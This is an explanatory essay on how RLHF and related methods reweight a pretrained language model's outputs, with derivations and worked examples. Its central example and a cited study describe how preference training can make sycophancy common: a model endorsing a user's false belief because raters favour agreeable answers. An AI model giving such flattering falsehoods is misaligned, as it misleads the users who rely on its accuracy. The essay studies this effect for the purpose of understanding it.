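# How training on human preferences shapes a pretrained language model, and the comparison with a market

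## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones and less likely to produce answers like the others. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The process resembles a market because people choose between outputs, and some critics argue from this resemblance that it rewards what raters like over what is accurate. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the training does at each step.

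### What a pretrained model can produce

A pretrained language model has learned to do one thing, which is to predict text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the output ends. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole output:

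$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and y₁ to y_T are the output's tokens. Every possible output has some probability, but most are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them.

A pretrained model can answer a single prompt in many ways. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. That answer was one draw from the many it could have produced. GPT-3 learned from web text, where such a question might open a physics forum thread, a school quiz or a comic story, each of which continues differently. In an invented example,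 100 draws might include 40 that add more quiz questions, 25 that tell a joke or a story, 20 that explain that the pumpkin bursts, and 15 that claim something false, perhaps in the same serious tone as the correct explanation.

Better prediction does not remove the false answers, because the text to be predicted includes people's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model has to represent the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

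Larger and newer pretrained models behave in the same way. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI gave further training, responds to the same words with Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

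### From example answers to a score

Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teach the sequence of steps that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT. The first step is fine-tuning on example answers. Contractors wrote the kind of answer OpenAI wanted for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on those examples, still using next-token prediction. This teaches the model the format of question and reply. A pretrained model may follow a question about the capital of France with further questions about Germany and Italy, as Lambert notes, while a fine-tuned one answers "Paris". In the pumpkin case, fine-tuning would make most of the quiz questions and stories unlikely, leaving the true and false explanations. The fine-tuned model is the starting model for the later steps.

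Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI collected rankings because people can usually tell the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Some developers also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale from slightly to strongly, but Lambert points out that training commonly reduces these replies to a record of which output won. He adds that the winner may be incorrect, because the least bad answer counts as preferred even when all of them are wrong.

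A few tens of thousands of rankings cannot cover every answer a model might write, so the third step fits a reward model to them, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its link to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that economists also use for choices between goods. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

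If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. A difference of 1 means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the winner. If the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is larger. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether such scores generalize to other people by splitting their raters into five groups and fitting reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted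 the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned was common to the raters rather than specific to one person. The scores predict people's choices, so they reflect truth and usefulness only to the extent that these influenced the raters.

### Training on the score

The last step needs prompts but no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole answer a single score, without indicating which sentences raised or lowered it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The process repeats with new answers from the updated model.

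Left to itself, this procedure would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, after the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The full objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

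where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and the averages run over the answers that π produces. The number β is the selection pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs and the more freely training follows the score. Many papers, including those of Rafailov and Ouyang, use the letter β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of β here.

InstructGPT's penalty had a weight of 0.02, or β = 50. At that setting, an answer loses about 0.05 points of reward if it has become ten times as probable as it was in the starting model, and a full point if it has become e⁵⁰ times as probable. A 200-token answer reaches that factor if each token has become about 28% more probable, so small changes in token probability add up to a significant penalty in long answers.

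Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers close to the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable for answers that differ more. The penalty also keeps replies varied, because without it the model could end up giving only a single high-scoring reply.

The procedure worked very well, judged by raters' choices. OpenAI's contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, the training optimised for raters' preferences, so a model would do well on this test by learning any quality that raters like, whether or not that quality helps users.

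### Other routes and other signals

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probabilities are those of the starting model reweighted by an exponential of the score. Rafailov and colleagues turned that relation round. Any trained model then implies a score for each answer:

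$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

C(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels, and the raters' choices can train the language model directly. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the model's text could degenerate. DPO doesn't need to sample new answers during training, which makes it much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, on control of sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, it did at least as well as reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same comparisons and choice formula, so both pass faults in the raters'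 preferences on to the model.

A larger change is to replace the human raters, either with a language model or with an objective check. With AI feedback, a language model compares the two answers, sometimes against principles written by people, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that this costs far less than human labelling and that early studies found comparable or better results on benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the judging model may pass on its own biases. AI feedback is also still a judgement, so an answer can win by making a good impression. A verifiable reward comes from an objective check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematical problem. Persuasive prose doesn't affect the result, and two wrong answers both fail. These checks only work for some tasks, since no test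 settles which of two condolence letters is better.

Developers can also build preference pairs from checks instead of human choices. They label a correct solution "preferred" and an incorrect one "rejected", then train on the pairs as though a person had chosen.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote sample answers. OpenAI compared their work with its own researchers' labels, using 75% agreement as a guideline for passing. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, roughly three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors agreed with one another's rankings about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI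 gave most comparisons to only one contractor. Customers wrote about four fifths of the prompts in the comparison data, and contractors wrote the rest. The contractors could not see what a customer wanted the answer for.

OpenAI asked the contractors to favour outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. One rule for hard cases was to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Such instructions can affect the finished model's answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT no longer described the pumpkin as a magnet, as GPT-3 had, but it began by claiming that nobody could accurately predict the result and then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues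 suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

Other companies gave raters more or less discretion. According to Coyne, Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement, while DeepMind asked its raters whether an output broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Coyne distinguishes OpenAI's contractors, who applied the researchers' judgement to new cases, from Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose own judgements served as evidence. A preference dataset records choices that people were paid to make under instructions, and these people are usually not the model's users.

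Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular models, often through vendors who deliver weekly batches under contract, and that a small contract costs around half a million dollars. Companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of their chat products, or show them two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train on these signals, and others use them only for evaluation.

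### History and present use

The method came from work on game-playing and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of agents' behaviour, then trained the agents with a reward predictor learned from those choices instead of a hand-written goal. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, using a reward model and a KL penalty in roughly their present form. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, and people rated the resulting summaries higher than those from models fine-tuned on examples alone. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions in 2022, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods later that year, with slight differences in data collection.

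Preference training has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition, divides training after pretraining into instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He writes that preference training mainly shapes style and instils preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, and that most current innovation is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers, a million preference pairs and then 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 mainly through large-scale training on checkable problems, and used preference reward models again in a final mixed stage. In several 2026 recipes, including those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers train a set of specialist models and distil them into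 one.

Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning a model's behaviour with human goals and values. This is compatible with Lambert's account, because RLHF can determine how a model addresses people without using most of the computing power or research effort. Companies repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on each new version of the model and training it again.

Human preferences may also be shaping the training signal less directly than before. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, the RLHF stage uses no new human labels. It takes prompts from an older preference dataset, ignores the human choices that came with them, and gets every score from an existing open reward model, minus a penalty for length. The largest companies do not publish their full recipes, so it is uncertain how far they have gone in this direction. Lambert describes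 the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

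## Selection as a reweighting of the model's outputs

Preference training has to balance high scores against closeness to the starting model. For any one prompt, a single set of output probabilities strikes the best balance:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the score, β is the selection pressure and π* is the ideal result of training. In words, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight, e^{βr}, and divided by a constant, Z. An output with a score of zero has a weight of 1, and at β = 1 each extra point multiplies the weight by about 2.7. The constant is the sum

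$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the relation that Rafailov and colleagues turned round to obtain DPO. Real training only approximates it.

### Four answers to a false belief

Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks how to unlock the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the starting model has only four possible answers. It can bluntly call the claim a myth, explain in detail why it is wrong, cheerfully offer tips for unlocking the other 90%, or hedge. The probabilities and scores below are invented.

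| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Probability × weight at β = 1 | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 15% | 4% |
| Detailed correction | 0.20 | 1 | 0.544 | 27% | 19% |
| Agreeable error | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 37% | 71% |
| Hedge | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 20% | 5% |

The fourth column sums to 1.983, which is Z at β = 1. The agreeable error started as the least likely answer, but at β = 1 it is the most likely, at 0.739/1.983, or about 37%. At β = 2 it accounts for 71% of outputs.

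For any two answers, Z cancels and only the difference in score matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that raters prefer A to B are e^{r(A)−r(B)}. At β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by those odds. Raters would prefer the agreeable error to the detailed correction 73% of the time, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, so training multiplies the error's probability relative to the correction by about 2.7. At β = 2 the factor is the square of those odds, about 7.4. The trained model can therefore produce a response in a very large majority of cases even if only a moderate majority of raters prefer it.

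An answer becomes more likely only if its weight exceeds Z, the average weight of the starting model's outputs. At β = 1, the detailed correction has a weight of 2.72, above the average of 1.98, and its probability rises from 20% to 27%. At β = 2, its weight is 7.39, but the average is 7.64, so its probability ends slightly below 20%. Raters preferred it to two of the three other answers, but stronger selection still made it less likely because the third scored higher.

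### Why the best balance has this form

The proof takes a few lines. Solving the formula for the score gives the expression that DPO uses, with π* as the trained model and log Z(x)/β as the constant C(x). Now let π be any candidate for the trained model. Putting that expression for r into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right]$$

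The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so training cannot change it. The average in the last term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only when π equals π*.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a quantity under a constraint. At the optimum, every answer must have the same score after subtracting its own share of the penalty, because otherwise moving some probability from an answer with a lower remaining score to one with a higher remaining score would improve the total. In the example at β = 1, the agreeable error has a score of 2 and a penalty term of log(0.373/0.10), or 1.32, which leaves 0.68. The blunt correction has a score of 0, but it has become half as likely as before, so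 its penalty term is negative and subtracting it also gives 0.68.

The objective's value at this optimum is also 0.68. For the starting model, the value is 0.40, its average score, because its penalty is zero. A model that always gave the agreeable error would have an average score of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, so its value would be −0.30. Without the penalty, that model would have the highest value of all.

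### The starting model as a prior

The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which gives the revised probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) match its terms to those of Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, the exponential of the score supplies the evidence, and Z is the normalising constant.

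Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, which one can think of as approval, and lets an output with score r receive approval with probability e^r. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no score may be above zero. This is harmless, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the formula's result unchanged. In the example, subtracting 2 from each score gives the agreeable error a 100% chance of approval, the detailed correction 37%, and the other two answers 14% each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer was the agreeable error, given that it received approval:

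$$\frac{0.10\times 1}{0.30\times 0.135+0.20\times 0.368+0.10\times 1+0.40\times 0.135}=0.37$$

The ideally trained model thus produces the outputs that the starting model would produce if someone filtered them for approval. A program could do this filtering without any training by drawing an answer from the starting model, keeping it with the probability above, and otherwise drawing again. In the example, it would need about 3.7 draws on average for each answer it kept.

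Doubling the selection pressure β squares each answer's weight, as if two independent raters both had to approve the answer. InstructGPT's setting of β = 50 corresponds to requiring approval from fifty independent raters, each with the approval rate for β = 1.

The word "evidence" can mislead, however, because this update uses information about approval. It moves towards whatever scores highly, whereas someone who updated on evidence about brains would move towards the corrections. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the result a Gibbs posterior and the exponential term a pseudo-likelihood. The term is used as a likelihood in the calculation, but it need not be the probability of anything observed.

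Korbak and his co-authors conclude from the Bayesian reading that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that without the penalty, a model would collapse onto its highest-scoring output even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They note that researchers have seen a loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. A method that trains the model towards a target distribution without maximising reward gets results comparable to those of RLHF. The argument is convincing about why outputs stay varied, but it has less bearing on which outputs become common, since the target distribution includes the score. Korbak and his co-authors also concede that their account gives little guidance on how large the penalty should be.

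### Keeping the best of several draws

Best-of-N sampling applies a similar selection without changing the model. A program draws N answers from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N increases the selection pressure.

The four-answer example is easy to work out directly. The agreeable error has the highest score, so the program returns it whenever it appears at least once among the N draws. Each draw misses it with probability 0.9, so the chance of returning it is

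$$1-0.9^N$$

The agreeable error wins whenever it appears among the N samples, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. The detailed correction wins when it appears and the agreeable error doesn't, which has probability 0.9^N − 0.7^N, or 42% for N = 4 and 18% for N = 16. As with the exponential weights, moderate selection favours the detailed correction and strong selection favours the error.

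However, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the agreeable error had a score of 200 instead of 2, the program would return it as often as before, while the exponential formula would give it almost all the probability even at β = 1. If the highest-scoring output has a probability of one in a million, best-of-N needs about 690,000 draws for an even chance of finding it, however high its score. Under the exponential formula, a high enough score can make any output likely, as long as its original probability is above zero.

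### Which behaviours become more common

People who study these models usually care about behaviours, such as agreeing with a false belief, which many differently worded outputs can share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact rule for them. Let g be any feature of an output that one can express as a number, for instance 1 if the output agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

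$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in the average of g, which for a yes-or-no behaviour is the change in its frequency. Cov is covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Since Z is positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^{βr} among the starting model's outputs.

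The result follows from the reweighting formula. The average of g after training is the starting model's average of g × e^{βr}, divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of g and putting both terms over Z gives the covariance of g and e^{βr} under the starting model, divided by Z.

In the example at β = 1, let g be 1 for the agreeable error and 0 for the other answers. The average of g × e^{βr} is 0.10 × 7.39, or 0.739. The average of g times the average of e^{βr} is 0.10 × 1.983, or 0.198. The covariance is the difference, 0.541, and dividing it by 1.983 gives 0.273. Adding this to the starting probability of 0.10 gives 0.373, the same 37% as before.

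Everything on the right side of the theorem refers to the starting model. So before doing any training, a developer could sample answers from that model, score them, and estimate which behaviours ideal training would increase.

The theorem is about correlation, so a behaviour can spread without affecting the scores. Suppose the detailed correction and the agreeable error both use bullet points, while the other two answers do not. At β = 1, the share of outputs with bullet points rises from 30% to 65%, even if no rater noticed them.

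### Averages and extremes

When selection is weak, the change in a behaviour's frequency is roughly β times the behaviour's covariance with the score itself. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if outputs that show it score higher on average than outputs that don't. Shapira and colleagues use this condition to trace sycophancy back to raters' choices, as discussed in a later section.

Comparing average scores can mislead when selection is stronger. In the four-answer example, the two corrections have an average score of 0.4, and so do the two other answers, so weak selection would leave the share of corrections almost unchanged from 50%. But the share falls to 43% at β = 1 and to 23% at β = 2, because the exponential weight favours extreme scores and the answer with the highest score is not a correction.

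Shapira and colleagues prove with a simple construction that the direction of change can even reverse as selection grows stronger. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false belief, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the belief; 95% of them score 0, and 5% are brilliant and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.15, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 50% to 58%. At β = 2 agreement falls to 26%, because the few brilliant corrections get most of the weight. A small test run with weak selection could therefore show agreement rising when a full run would reduce it.

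Shapira and colleagues also tested whether average scores predict the direction of change with real reward models. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then compared the two groups' average scores. Next they applied best-of-N to answers from a different, instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the endorsing answers had scored higher, and decreased where the corrections had. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because they used the same kind of score to group the prompts and to select the answers. The result is still informative because a gap in average scores on one set of answers predicted the outcome on another set, despite the possible reversals.

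### The same equation in evolutionary biology

In evolutionary biology, the covariance theorem corresponds to one part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes it as a link between the change in a trait's average and two quantities, the covariance of the trait with fitness and the change that occurs in transmission from parent to offspring. The equation is commonly written as

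$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

where z is the trait, w is fitness, meaning the number of organisms of a type in the next generation divided by the number in this one, and a bar marks an average. To apply the equation to preference training, read each possible output as a type of organism and its probability as that type's share of the population. The weight e^{βr} then corresponds to fitness, and Z to average fitness. The behaviour g is the trait.

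The second term is zero for language model outputs, because making a text more probable doesn't change whether it agrees with the false belief. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this fact in a small simulated setting with a finite number of prompts and actions. Since each trait score is fixed, the change in the average score at every training step equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness, and adding up these changes gives the trait's full trajectory over training.

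The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any change in a population. If we define an output's relative fitness as its new probability divided by its old one, the covariance rule holds for every possible training method. The reweighting formula is a substantive claim because it specifies that this fitness will be e^{βr}/Z.

Biologists and learning theorists have linked the same mathematics to Bayesian updating. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) equates relative fitness with relative likelihood, the factor by which evidence changes a hypothesis's probability. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) also states that selection without any change in transmission has the algebra of a Bayesian update, but notes that this doesn't guarantee that a process will converge or maximize average fitness. The comparison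 with evolution is also limited because mutation supplies natural populations with new types, and the reweighting formula has no equivalent.

### What reweighting cannot reach

An output that starts with a probability of zero keeps it, because zero times any weight is zero. The penalty in the objective has the same effect, since it becomes infinite for a model that gives such an output any probability. In practice this limit rarely applies strictly. Zhao points out that language models give nearly every token a probability above zero, so a whole output's probability can be extremely small but is usually not zero.

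For a rare output, the formula gives the score it would need to become common. Suppose an output has a starting probability of one in a million and all other outputs have the same score as each other. To reach even odds against all of them together, its weight must be about a million times theirs. The score advantage Δr must therefore satisfy

$$e^{\beta\,\Delta r}\approx 10^6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r\approx\frac{13.8}{\beta}$$

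or roughly 14/β. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3/β to the score it needs. Almost any particular long text is far rarer than one in a million, but a behaviour's starting frequency is the sum over all the texts that show it, which may be quite large.

Behaviours that the starting model always or never shows cannot shift at all. Shapira and colleagues make this visible by rewriting their theorem for yes-or-no behaviours:

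$$\text{change in frequency}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here p is the behaviour's starting frequency, m₁ is the average weight of outputs that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that don't. If p is 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is zero, so the frequency doesn't change. Suppose outputs that agree with a false belief have 7.4 times the average weight of those that don't. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%.

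The paper concludes that the amplification effectively disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. This is right for moderate selection, but p(1 − p) is only one factor in the formula. The weights grow exponentially with β, so strong selection can still make a very rare behaviour common. Amplification is impossible only when the behaviour's frequency is exactly zero or one.

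### Where actual training differs

With InstructGPT's setting of β = 50, perfect optimisation would turn a one-in-a-million output into half of all outputs for that prompt if it scored just 0.28 points higher than its rivals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer an output with that advantage only 57% of the time. Actual training is unlikely to reach this ideal, because the algorithm can score only answers that the model produces, and an answer this rare would probably never turn up.

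Training involves other approximations too. Proximal policy optimisation changes the model in many small steps, and developers stop after a limited amount of computing. Fan notes that practical RLHF algorithms maximise substitutes for the exact objective and may not reach its optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters. The reward model is also an estimate from a finite number of comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues accept that its errors could alter the effects they predict, particularly under over-optimisation. Best-of-N avoids the problems of training because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and selects exactly according to the scores it is given.

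A more basic difference is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training makes the agreeable error more likely in reply to the question about brains, it may also make the model more agreeable about history or medicine, on prompts that no rater or reward model scored. The KL penalty offers little direct protection there, since developers compute it only on the training prompts. Selection among answers to some prompts can therefore make a very rare behaviour common on another, which the formula does not allow.

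## Whether preference training creates behaviour or only selects it

Reweighting can only raise the probability of text the starting model could already produce, but that model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. If a tiny probability is enough for a behaviour to count as already present, training never creates behaviour, and we learn very little from the claim that it only selects. Researchers who disagree about whether training adds new behaviour often have different tests in mind for what the model could do before.

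### Four meanings of "already in the model"

Suppose a user pastes in the budget for a new café and asks for help with the wording. The budget mistakenly lists one month's rent as the rent for the whole year. After preference training, the model tactfully points out the mistake in 80% of its answers. The table shows four ways to test whether the starting model already had this behaviour. The results are invented.

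| Meaning of "already in the model" | Test on the starting model | Result | What training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appears in an ordinary sample | Draw one answer | 1 answer in 5,000 mentions the mistake | Created the behaviour |
| It appears within many samples | Draw 10,000 answers | An 86% chance that at least one mentions it | Selected the behaviour |
| A suitable prompt brings it out | Ask for comments from a kind but careful accountant | 30% of answers mention it | Made it the default |
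| Its component skills are present | Ask for the yearly rent, and separately for tactful criticism of a menu | Good answers to both | Combined existing skills |

All four descriptions fit the same training run. If the starting model could not multiply a monthly rent by twelve, it would fail every test, and training would have to supply the arithmetic too.

The result of repeated sampling also depends on how long one keeps going. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k answers is

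$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability p = 1/5,000 per answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.02% in one answer, 5% in 256 and 86% in 10,000. A researcher who sampled only 256 answers would probably conclude that the starting model lacked the behaviour.

### Many attempts at problems with known answers

Most experiments on this question use verifiable rewards, because a program can then check thousands of answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after training with these rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments started from pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting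 models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter starting model than for its trained version.

An example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, while a trained model solves 60 of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the starting model 5. With 128 attempts, the trained model solves 60 and the starting model nearly all 100.

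A model with many attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model gave at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 out of 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, which followed the same pattern, because guesses almost never pass a full set of unit tests.

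Yue and colleagues also measured how well the starting model predicted the trained model's answers. On two competition problems, it predicted them about as well as its own most likely answers. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the pass@k comparison. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve.

However, selection alone cannot explain why the trained models solved fewer problems at large k. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, ideal reweighting raises the chance of success on every problem that the starting model sometimes solves, so pass@k could not fall at any k. Something else in actual training must cause the fall, such as changes learned on one problem that make the model worse at another. Reduced variety in the model's answers accounts for part of it. When Yue and colleagues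 sampled more randomly from the trained model, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its starting model at every k tested. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the example solutions, so training didn't depend on the starting model finding them itself.

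### One format displaces the others

Companies rarely publish a full list of their pretraining data, so it is hard to know whether a trained behaviour began there. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data they had chosen. The data included general mathematical text and three datasets of solutions, each in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs, written in a different style in each dataset, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded correct final answers and tracked which format the models used.

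A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period, though its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. Training could also favour a format other than the one the model had used most at the start. Another model began with 62% of its outputs in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it settled on TinyGSM's.

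The model did not always settle on the most accurate format either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model began with a similar mix of formats but this time settled on OpenMathInstruct1's, although TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the other model. Model size also mattered. With the same three formats in its pretraining data, the 1-billion-parameter model came to favour ordinary language, perhaps because it was better able to solve problems that way.

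Every winning format was already in use before training, so by the sampling test these are cases of selection. But ideal reweighting would not have eliminated the other formats. A correct program and a correct explanation in words earn the same reward, so their relative frequency should stay the same. If one format supplies 60% of answers to a problem and is right 10% of the time, while another supplies 30% and is right 20% of the time, both supply the same number of correct answers. Even unlimited selection pressure would then leave the two equally common. Actual training probably favours one format more strongly because it keeps sampling from the updated model. A format that gets slightly ahead supplies more of the rewarded answers, which can put it further ahead.

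Training also changed a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which has only one format. The model became more accurate and followed the dataset's conventions more consistently, for instance by restating the question at the top of each program.

### Choosing strategies and combining skills

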